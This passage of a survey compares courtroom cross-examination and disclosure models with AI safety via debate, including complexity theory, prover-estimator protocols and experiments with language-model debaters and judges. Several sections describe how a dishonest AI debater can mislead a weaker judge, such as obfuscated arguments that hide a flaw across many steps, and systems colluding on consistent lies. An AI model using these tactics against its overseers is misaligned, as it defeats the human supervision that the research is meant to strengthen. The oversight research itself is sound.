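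The thesis mentioned above reaches a stronger conclusion, that the adversarial procedure leads to fewer errors when evidence is verifiable and costly to collect. It attributes this mainly to the advocate who bears the burden of proof. Neither result means that the parties will spend the right amount. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost. However, the parties' spending under that procedure depends mainly on their wealth, whereas the state controls all spending on the investigation under the inquisitorial procedure.

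These results differ partly because the parties have different reasons to search. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the decision maker can commit to bonuses, so she can offer an advocate more if his opponent makes him less likely to win. In Kartik and colleagues' model, she cannot promise payments and acts on what she believes. Their main result requires each expert's payoff to rise in proportion to that belief. If the verdict is all-or-nothing, one party may search harder because the other does. For example, a seller who wins by default has no reason to search unless the buyer is likely to produce evidence he would have to answer.

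What the judge learns also depends on whether the parties search the same evidence. In the baseline model of Kartik and colleagues, the experts' findings are independent given the state. Parties who search the same files find it harder to keep a document from the judge, but they may also gain less from searching, as the example of the exchange shows. If the seller fails to find a document that the buyer is hiding, the seller's lawyer can still question the buyer about it.

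### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, a lawyer questions a witness called by the other side. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but also warned that a lawyer could use it to make the truth look false. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models questioning that gives the judge information about whether the witness's side withheld evidence, but produces no new fact about the dispute.

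In the model, both parties search the same body of evidence. It always contains one fallible item, such as an inspector's report, and sometimes a second item that settles the matter, such as the result of digging up the foundation. Nobody knows in advance whether the second item exists. Each party decides how much to spend on searching, and if his search succeeds, he finds all the evidence. Both then choose what to show the judge, who must rule for one of them. The buyer bears the burden of proof.

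If the buyer shows only a favourable report and the seller shows nothing, the report may be all there is. But the buyer may also have learned from the dig that the foundation is sound, and kept quiet about it. The seller's lawyer can then question him. His answers may range from candid to evasive. A buyer who hid something tends to be more evasive, but some honest buyers are evasive too. The lawyer's choice of questions determines how evasive a buyer must be to fail the cross-examination. No line of questioning can perfectly separate honest buyers from dishonest ones, because if one could, nobody would hide anything.

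The more likely the seller is to have found the evidence, the more his silence reassures the judge that the buyer hid nothing. If both parties were certain to have the same evidence, this kind of cross-examination would be pointless, because the seller would produce any item the buyer withheld.

In Fluet and Lanzi's main illustration, the seller cannot search for evidence. Suppose that in 100 such disputes, with numbers chosen to fit their assumptions, the buyer shows only a report in their own favour. The foundation is cracked in 60 cases and sound in 40, and in 20 of the sound cases the buyer has hidden the result of the dig. Without cross-examination, the judge finds for the buyer every time and is wrong in the 40 cases where the foundation is sound.

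The seller's lawyer wants as many buyers as possible to fail, but if the questions are so harsh that nearly every honest buyer fails, the judge will ignore the result. The lawyer therefore makes them just harsh enough that the judge considers a crack no more likely than not when a buyer fails. Suppose that 45 per cent of 60 honest buyers and 90 per cent of 30 dishonest ones fail. Of these 54 buyers, 27 have a cracked foundation and 27 a sound one. The judge finds for the seller in all 54 cases because the buyer has not met his burden, but she would be right just as often if she found for the buyer. The questioning makes some of her mistakes favour the seller instead of the buyer, but she makes as many as before.

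| Procedure | Buyer wins, correctly | Buyer wins, wrongly | Seller wins, correctly | Seller wins, wrongly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Cross-examination only | 33 | 13 | 27 | 27 | 40 |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 54 | 26 | 14 | 6 | 32 |

These figures treat the evidence as fixed. If the buyer instead chooses how hard to search for it, cross-examination makes the verdicts less accurate overall. With cross-examination, he wins only 46 of these 100 cases instead of all of them, so evidence is worth less to him and he searches less.

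This assumes that the judge understands how the lawyer chose the questions. If she took any failure as proof of concealment, the lawyer could ask questions that every buyer would fail, and the judge would be wrong in all 60 cases where the foundation was cracked.

### Re-examination

In re-examination (or redirect examination), the witness's own lawyer asks further questions after the cross-examination. Rebuttal rounds in AI debate give a similar chance to respond. The buyer's lawyer tries to show that some of the answers that looked bad are more consistent with honesty than with concealment. In the example, this might succeed for 34 of the 54 buyers who failed. Of these 34, 21 have a cracked foundation and 13 have a sound one, so the judge should find for the buyers in this group.

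The seller's lawyer can therefore no longer get the judge to treat mildly evasive answers the same as very evasive ones. The failures that survive re-examination are those that justify finding for the seller on their own. In the example, 10 per cent of honest buyers and 60 per cent of dishonest ones now fail, and the number of errors falls from 40 to 32. Fluet and Lanzi show that the judge would do equally well by asking the questions herself, if she could use the same tests. Their result requires that the second lawyer can refine whatever the first one's questions revealed, which is how their model meets Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for useful competition.

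Their full model also lets the seller search. In their numerical example, the two states are equally likely, the report is right 70 per cent of the time and the conclusive item exists in half of all cases. A judge who could see all the evidence would be right 85 per cent of the time. The table compares two kinds of test equally good at telling honest witnesses from dishonest ones. The harsher kind more often makes a witness look dishonest, whether or not he is.

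| Procedure | Buyer finds the evidence | Seller finds the evidence | Honest buyers who fail | Dishonest buyers who fail | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Milder test, cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Milder test, with re-examination | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Harsher test, cross-examination only | 76% | 13% | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
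| Harsher test, with re-examination | 83% | 38% | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

Cross-examination makes both parties search less. The buyer has less to gain from finding evidence, and the seller can question the buyer instead of looking for the conclusive item himself. Fluet and Lanzi prove that, without re-examination, verdicts become less accurate whenever the tests are informative enough to matter. They reach the same conclusion for a seller who knows the truth from the start, and for one whose lawyer refuses to attack a buyer he knows to be honest.

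Re-examination helps the judge make better use of whatever the buyer finds, even after allowing for the seller's weaker search. But the buyer still finds evidence less often than he would without any questioning, and Fluet and Lanzi cannot say which effect is generally larger. In their example, accuracy rises slightly with the milder test and falls slightly with the harsher one. Even the harsher test may be worthwhile if society also cares about costs. Their cost formula puts the parties' combined spending on searching at about 7.9 per cent of the amount at stake, compared with 9.8 per cent without questioning, but it leaves out what the lawyers charge for the examination.

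## Debate as a check on arguments when both sides know the same things

If both parties are certain to have the same evidence, a lawyer gains nothing by asking what the other side has hidden. A second party can still help a judge who has all the evidence but lacks the time or skill to work out what it implies, by telling her where to look.

Suppose the house dispute is about whether the foundation carries more than 95 tonnes, the most it can bear. The judge has a file listing eight loads: 12, 9, 15, 11, 14, 8, 13 and 18 tonnes. They add up to 100 tonnes, so the foundation is overloaded. Assume the judge can do a few additions but has time to look up only one load. The seller's engineer claims the total is 90.

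The judge makes the seller's engineer split his claim in two. He says that the first four loads come to 47 tonnes and the last four to 43. The buyer's engineer, who has read the same file, disputes the 43, so the seller's engineer splits it into 22 for the fifth and sixth loads and 21 for the last two. The buyer's engineer disputes the 21, and the seller's engineer splits it into 13 for the seventh load and 8 for the eighth. The buyer's engineer disputes the 8, so the judge looks up the eighth load and finds it recorded as 18 tonnes.

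The judge checked that each pair of figures added up to the one before, so the seller's engineer could choose where to hide the missing ten tonnes but had to hide them somewhere. If the total really had been 90, he could have given true figures throughout, and the load the judge looked up would have matched. So the honest side wins in both cases. The same procedure takes ten splits for 1,024 loads and twenty for about a million. If the judge heard only the seller's engineer and looked up one of 1,024 loads at random, she would find a single false entry about once in a thousand disputes.

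### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with a game of this kind. Two systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing, and one system's win is the other's loss. The systems learn by self-play, as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

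In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, prices and weather, but the debate follows a single line of argument until neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

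Unlike litigants, the two systems choose which answers to defend, and both may defend the same one. A system can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive human debaters lose marks if they leave any point unanswered.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question in any given setting. The claim holds in the example of the eight loads because the judge can look up the disputed entry. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody can show the judge the coin. The zero-sum argument about claims the judge cannot verify leads to the same conclusion.

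### What a judge can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues compare debate with other kinds of supervision using complexity theory, which classifies questions by the resources needed to answer them. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the question. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check that a school timetable has no clashes, even though finding such a timetable may be very hard. *PSPACE* contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win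 in a board game with a limited number of moves.

In the table, q is the question and H is the judge's polynomial-time procedure for deciding whether Alice, who argues for "yes", has won.

| Statements the judge hears | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P |
| One, from Alice | some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP |
| One from Alice, then one from Bob | some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y | Second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
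| Alternating, with their number polynomial in n | Alice has a winning reply at every turn | PSPACE |

A single reporter can supply a proof, x. Adding an opponent lets the judge decide whether x survives every possible objection, and further rounds add replies to the objections. Every question in PSPACE can be written as an alternating game of this kind, so optimal debate can answer all of them. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

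Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work, for example in checking a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After a hundred halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge just has to check that the counts add up and test that number. However, the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without mistakes.

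A single reporter is limited to NP only if he hands over a proof and the judge does not question him. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a judge who asks one party randomly chosen questions can decide everything in PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that Shamir's result does not hold for computations that consult an *oracle*, a source of answers, such as human judgement, whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The result for debate does hold for them, which is a major reason AI researchers use two parties.

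Chen and colleagues show that one party can still be enough if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it would stay the same if a small share of the oracle's answers changed. If a conclusion could survive errors in 5 per cent of the entries, a liar would have to falsify more than 5 per cent, and a judge who checked 59 entries at random would catch him at least 95 per cent of the time. One party is also enough if the oracle has a particular algebraic structure. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no one-party method works for every computation with an oracle. If a single entry can change the result, as in the example of the eight loads, a judge without an opponent to guide her may have to check every entry.

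### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they took turns revealing. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. One debater always argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge.

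| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate, liar can change the false digit | Accuracy with debate, liar names the false digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar could choose whichever of the nine false digits worked best for the image, but had to stick to it. Having to commit to one digit hurt the liar far more than two extra pixels helped the honest player.

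These results do not show what a second debater adds, because they compare debate with random pixels and not with a single debater who picks all the pixels. The judge also had too little evidence, rather than evidence that was too hard to understand. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Because the judge had learned from randomly chosen pixels, it drew no conclusion from what a debater chose to show or leave out. This made it much like the naive judge in the disclosure models, who benefits from hearing opposed parties with the same verifiable evidence.

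The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so when the digit was a 5, an honest player could not rule out an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9.

Irving and colleagues also played an informal version in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel. If Alice said that a point was the cat's green eye and Bob did not use his pixel to refute her, he in effect admitted she was right about the colour. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but did not test this formally.

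### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters have limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design protocols in which the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. If two systems debate a draft contract, for example, a person might have to read only a few sentences, no matter how long the contract is. The results also apply when human judgements vary at random.

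The protocols require a debater to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, even though nobody will read most of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in this form can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when a version that another AI system could check is quite short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, where each step combines two earlier values. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the step's two inputs and its output. For a computation with m steps, this takes log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

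The same method can check the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice can write out every step by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob can point to a mistake. The judge therefore needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n to settle any question that a debate of polynomial length can decide. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, she must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, has fewer than 2ᵏ places where she might look. Choosing at random where to look would lower this minimum by at most about three bits, even if she accepted an error rate of one third.

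This calculation again assumes debaters with unlimited power, so Bob can always find the wrong step. It also assumes the judge can reliably look up any bit of the input or of what the debaters wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could read as little if the debaters were limited.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

A debater with limited power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem from tests in which people debated physics questions. The dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments *obfuscated*.

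One simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime but have not factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and so has no prime factors at all. The honest debater can run a quick test proving that the number has factors, so he knows one of the two claims is false. But he can't say which one without knowing something about the factors that nobody knows. If he guesses, the dishonest debater splits the disputed range again.

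The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest proof, that one of its steps must be wrong but he cannot tell which. The judge then sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other calls flawed, and any step she checks will almost certainly be correct. Suppose she initially thinks an argument of 1,024 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. If she checks one step at random and finds it correct, her confidence that the argument is sound rises from 50 to 50.02 per cent.

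Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They could not find a similar warning sign in the physics debates. The honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any of many steps could undermine them. One had about thirty steps with less than half of it written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step.

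They describe a general recipe for building these arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He then argues that the claim is true and that it implies his answer. If his answer is wrong, at least one of these steps must fail, but he need not know which. He then supports each step in the same way, dividing the doubt among so many steps that no single one looks suspicious.

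Obfuscated arguments are a particular problem when both debaters know the same things, because the opponent cannot find a flaw that the debater making the argument could not find. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be equally strong so that neither could tell lies the other could not refute. This helps when the liar knows which step is false. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect. But if the argument is obfuscated, the opponent might then learn that the other debater meant to mislead without learning where the flaw is.

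Barnes and Christiano had already solved several other problems in their debates. For example, to stop a debater from using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute. But this only forces the debater to be consistent, and an obfuscated argument can be consistent.

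One analysis concluded that the original hope for debate was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, the version of NP in which the judge may use random choices to check the proof. In this analogy, the second debater no longer widens the range of questions the judge can decide, because MA needs only one party to supply the proof, but he can still greatly reduce how much of the proof she has to read.

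### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two parties different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the various combinations of true and false sub-claims are, but does not have to find a false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim for further debate and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses in the same proportion if she is wrong.

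Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither party knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that all four are equally likely to be it. By his answer, the main claim is certainly false, even though each sub-claim is 75 per cent likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says that 75 per cent is too low, she gains 0.25 when it is true and loses 0.75 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. If all four sub-claims had been true and Bob had given the same answer, she would have gained 0.25 every time.

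The protocol repeats this at each level and uses human judgement only at the end. The possible reward grows each round, so an honest Alice can eventually recover what she lost to a dishonest Bob in earlier rounds. Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice cannot, on average, tell them apart from the truth, so he does not need to know more than she does.

For an honest Alice to win, the protocol requires two conditions:

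- There is a way of splitting the problem such that Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly.
- That way of splitting is *stable*. If each sub-claim's probability of being wrong rises by at most ε, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must rise by at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

An argument with twelve necessary steps has a ρ of 12. If Bob lowers the probability of each step by five percentage points, he can lower the probability of the conclusion by 60. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such delicate arguments with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Here ρ is only 4, so the same five-point reductions lower the conclusion's probability by at most 20 points.

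If the argument is unstable, a dishonest Alice still cannot win on average, but an honest Alice may lose. The protocol therefore avoids false conclusions but rejects some true ones. The long honest arguments in the physics debates might be rejected unless the debater could find a more stable way to make the same case.

Bob's effort can also be large. The limit in the proof grows about eightfold with each additional sub-claim per split, so the number of sub-claims has to stay small. To guarantee that Alice usually answers correctly, the limit must also grow by a factor of at least ρ² with each level of splitting, or 16 when ρ is 4. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which also defined stability differently.

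### Debaters who must learn how the judge decides

In most of this theory, the debaters know how the judge will respond to an argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from her verdicts. In each round, a proposer answers a new question and exchanges arguments with a responder. Both then hear the verdict but never learn whether the answer was correct.

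Opposed debaters can fail to learn if they have the wrong objective. In one example, the same question comes up in every round, and the proposer can use a conclusive argument or an inconclusive one but doesn't know which is which. If he uses the inconclusive one, the judge accepts whatever the responder says. A responder who cares only about his worst-case number of losses has no reason to prefer any strategy over another, because a perfect proposer would beat him in every round. So he may just agree with the proposer. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, which has a one in four chance of happening, the mistake is never corrected.

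Lechner and colleagues therefore propose that each debater should minimise *regret*. The responder's regret counts only the losses he could have avoided. In this example, the responder then always contradicts the proposer, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. They prove that the total number of mistakes never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret.

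Even then, opposition can be worse than cooperation. In another example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. Cooperating debaters can choose their arguments to find out how the judge decides, even if this means losing a round.

In this model, cooperating debaters both want as few wrong answers as possible. They are closer to honest reporters than to two advocates on the same side, so the result does not show that a judge should let self-interested parties cooperate. Irving and colleagues warn that if a trainer rewarded both systems for seeming honest, the systems could agree on consistent lies.

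Lechner and colleagues also find that a few wrong verdicts can lead debaters to make many more mistakes. Let d be the smallest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee with a perfect judge, assuming they do not act at random. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, there are problems in which any pair of cooperating debaters makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k false ones, the number of mistakes grows roughly like k over a long run. Leaving constants aside, if d is 20 and the judge is wrong in 1 per cent of rounds, debaters could be wrong in about 20 per cent. A randomised strategy can keep the expected number of mistakes below 16kd.

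### When drawing conclusions is costly

Economic models of disclosure mostly count the evidence the judge receives and assume that she can work out everything it implies without effort. In those models, a second party with the same evidence can help bring it to her but has nothing to add once she has all of it. Such a judge could add up 1,024 loads herself without ever making a mistake.

Now suppose that the judge can check only one load, and that there is an even chance that the seller's engineer has misstated one. If she hears only from the engineer and checks a load at random, she errs in 49.95 per cent of cases. An opponent who can locate the false entry reduces her error rate to zero, as would an honest reporter whom she knew to be honest. If the opponent has to guess, her error rate returns to 49.95 per cent. The documents are the same in every case, so a model that counts only evidence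 would not capture the difference.

A judge in a debate may need help understanding a file she already has, whereas even Milgrom's buyer with limited attention fully understands each observation he sees.

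## Experiments with language models: one consultant compared with two debaters

Researchers can test what a second party adds by hiding a text from the judge. In the usual design, two debaters read the same short story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees the question, the two possible answers and what the debaters say, but not the story. In consultancy, one consultant reads the story and argues for one of the answers. Because the debaters have the same evidence, a lone consultant could show the judge anything the second debater could. If the judge still does better with two debaters, it is probably because they want the judge to see different evidence.

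Most of these experiments use questions from QuALITY, a reading test whose harder questions people tend to get wrong if they only skim the passage. The parties can quote from the passage, and software marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the text. The judge can therefore verify the quotations, while the rest of what the parties say is close to cheap talk.

### What else changes with the number of parties

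Experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right in 50 per cent of cases, as would a judge who never did. If a capable model could choose its own side, it would often pick the right answer, and a judge could do well just by believing it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, accept that assigning the wrong answer half the time probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

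Two debaters also write more than one consultant unless the experimenters even out the lengths. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) doubled the consultant's limits on text and quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) capped every transcript at 900 words, with 300 words per consultant speech and 150 per debater speech.

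A judge who already knows the answer will look accurate whether she hears one consultant or two debaters. Both studies used old science fiction stories, which few judges would know. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges began 91 per cent of debates with between 45 and 55 per cent confidence in each answer. Khan and colleagues also measured how often judges were right without hearing from anyone.

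The software that checks quotations works the same way with one party or two, but the results may depend on it. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to notice.

### Debates about a hidden text

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to act as debaters, consultants and judges. The judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimate that someone who had read the story would have been right about 92.5 per cent of the time.

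The amount of text cannot explain the gain from debate, because the debates were only 68 per cent as long as the consultancies and contained 61 per cent as much quoted evidence. Consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The disclosure models predict this failure when a judge is not sceptical enough of silence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage. However, the researchers did not fully randomise the comparison. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy procedure in June.

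The judges also gave probabilities, which Michael and colleagues scored with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who gave even odds at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 with two human debaters and −1.24 with a human consultant. Judges with a consultant were right about three times in four, but they tended to be overconfident, and the scoring rule heavily penalises confident mistakes.

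When GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did the arguing, adding a second debater made no clear difference. Human judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, so they had less need of an opponent to expose the deception. They were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent).

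Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. Two copies debated each other, and either people or a third copy judged. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy, which could not see the story, chose the most persuasive one.

| Who argued and who judged | Judge alone | One consultant | Two debaters | Judge who has read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
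| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued and judged (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The last column corresponds to the honest reporter, and its figures for human judges are estimates. The model judge closed about 60 per cent of the gap between knowing nothing and reading the whole story when it heard two debaters, but very little of it when it heard one consultant.

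As Khan and colleagues selected for greater persuasiveness, judges became more accurate with debaters and less accurate with consultants. A more persuasive consultant misleads the judge more often when it argues for the wrong answer. In a debate, greater skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, presumably because the story contained better quotations for the right answer.

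Khan and colleagues also tried debates and consultancies with only quotations or only arguments. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. In these tasks, the second debater probably helped more by disclosing evidence than by correcting the first debater's reasoning. Model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and letting human judges ask questions did not change their accuracy.

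The models in these comparisons had no special training in debate, although Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, as a debater in a side experiment. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael studied such training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), also with QuALITY questions. They assigned debaters to the wrong answer half the time and trained them on a judge's preferences between arguments. This training made judges more accurate, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding about persuasive debaters.

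### When the judge can see everything

If the judge has all the evidence, a second party can help only by checking arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested judges with and without all the evidence, using nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, everyone had the same material. In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were models of equal or lower ability.

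Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy in every task. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge's unaided answer, though it did not beat the same judge reading the article. In the other tasks, where the judge could see everything, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy in those tasks may therefore arise because the consultant defends wrong answers half the time.

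The same researchers also let the consultant choose its answer. The judge then believed it as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often but also accepted slightly fewer right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when this kind of check works. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and then argued for it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The proposer, critic and judge all saw the whole problem, and neither the proposer nor the critic had evidence the other lacked.

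The researchers measured the judge's performance by *macro-F1*. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted with the share of accepted solutions that were correct. The score for incorrect solutions works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of 41 per cent, because she rejects none of the incorrect ones.

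| Model that proposed and criticised | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
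| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns count only correct verdicts, and their programming figures come from a sample of transcripts. The critic made a statistically significant difference in the first three pairings. It helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

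Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at recognising wrong solutions than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether one condition would be enough. The researchers treat the rule as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

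Where the critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so a trainer who trusted the critic could have used its opinion directly. The judge would matter more if the critic had a reason to lie. This critic could agree with the proposer and was not trained to win debates, so it was more like a second reader giving an honest opinion than an advocate.

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judge did no measurably worse. In the successful pairings, it reached the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not help as much as adding a critic, so the critic's benefit was not simply due to more computation.

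### Two parties who may change their answers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a procedure in which two models try to agree. They collected expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, and evaluated those where exactly one answer was right. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Both models in a pair saw the same question, and neither had extra documents.

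In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, the models looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The table shows averages over both pairs, three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| Source of the final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
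| Judge after two separate arguments, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger model in each pair, without a judge | 64.6% |

One of the two proposed answers was always right, so a judge who guessed at random would have been right half the time. On average, judges did no better than that with debates. They did worse with debates than with two arguments written separately, so these judges seem to have lost information when the models argued with each other.

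The 62.1 per cent result depends very little on the judge. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The result therefore mostly reflects how often two cooperative models settled on the right answer. They would have done slightly better if the weaker model had always deferred to the stronger one.

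Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also varied between pairs of models, averaging 21.3 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking but 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges for the second pair by ability, disagreement resolution did better with the weakest judges and debate did slightly better with the others.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly, and they acknowledge that dishonest models would make both procedures vulnerable. A buyer and a seller who each want to win would have no reason to look for common ground, so this experiment does not show that a court should ask them to do so.

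### Training a model against a critic

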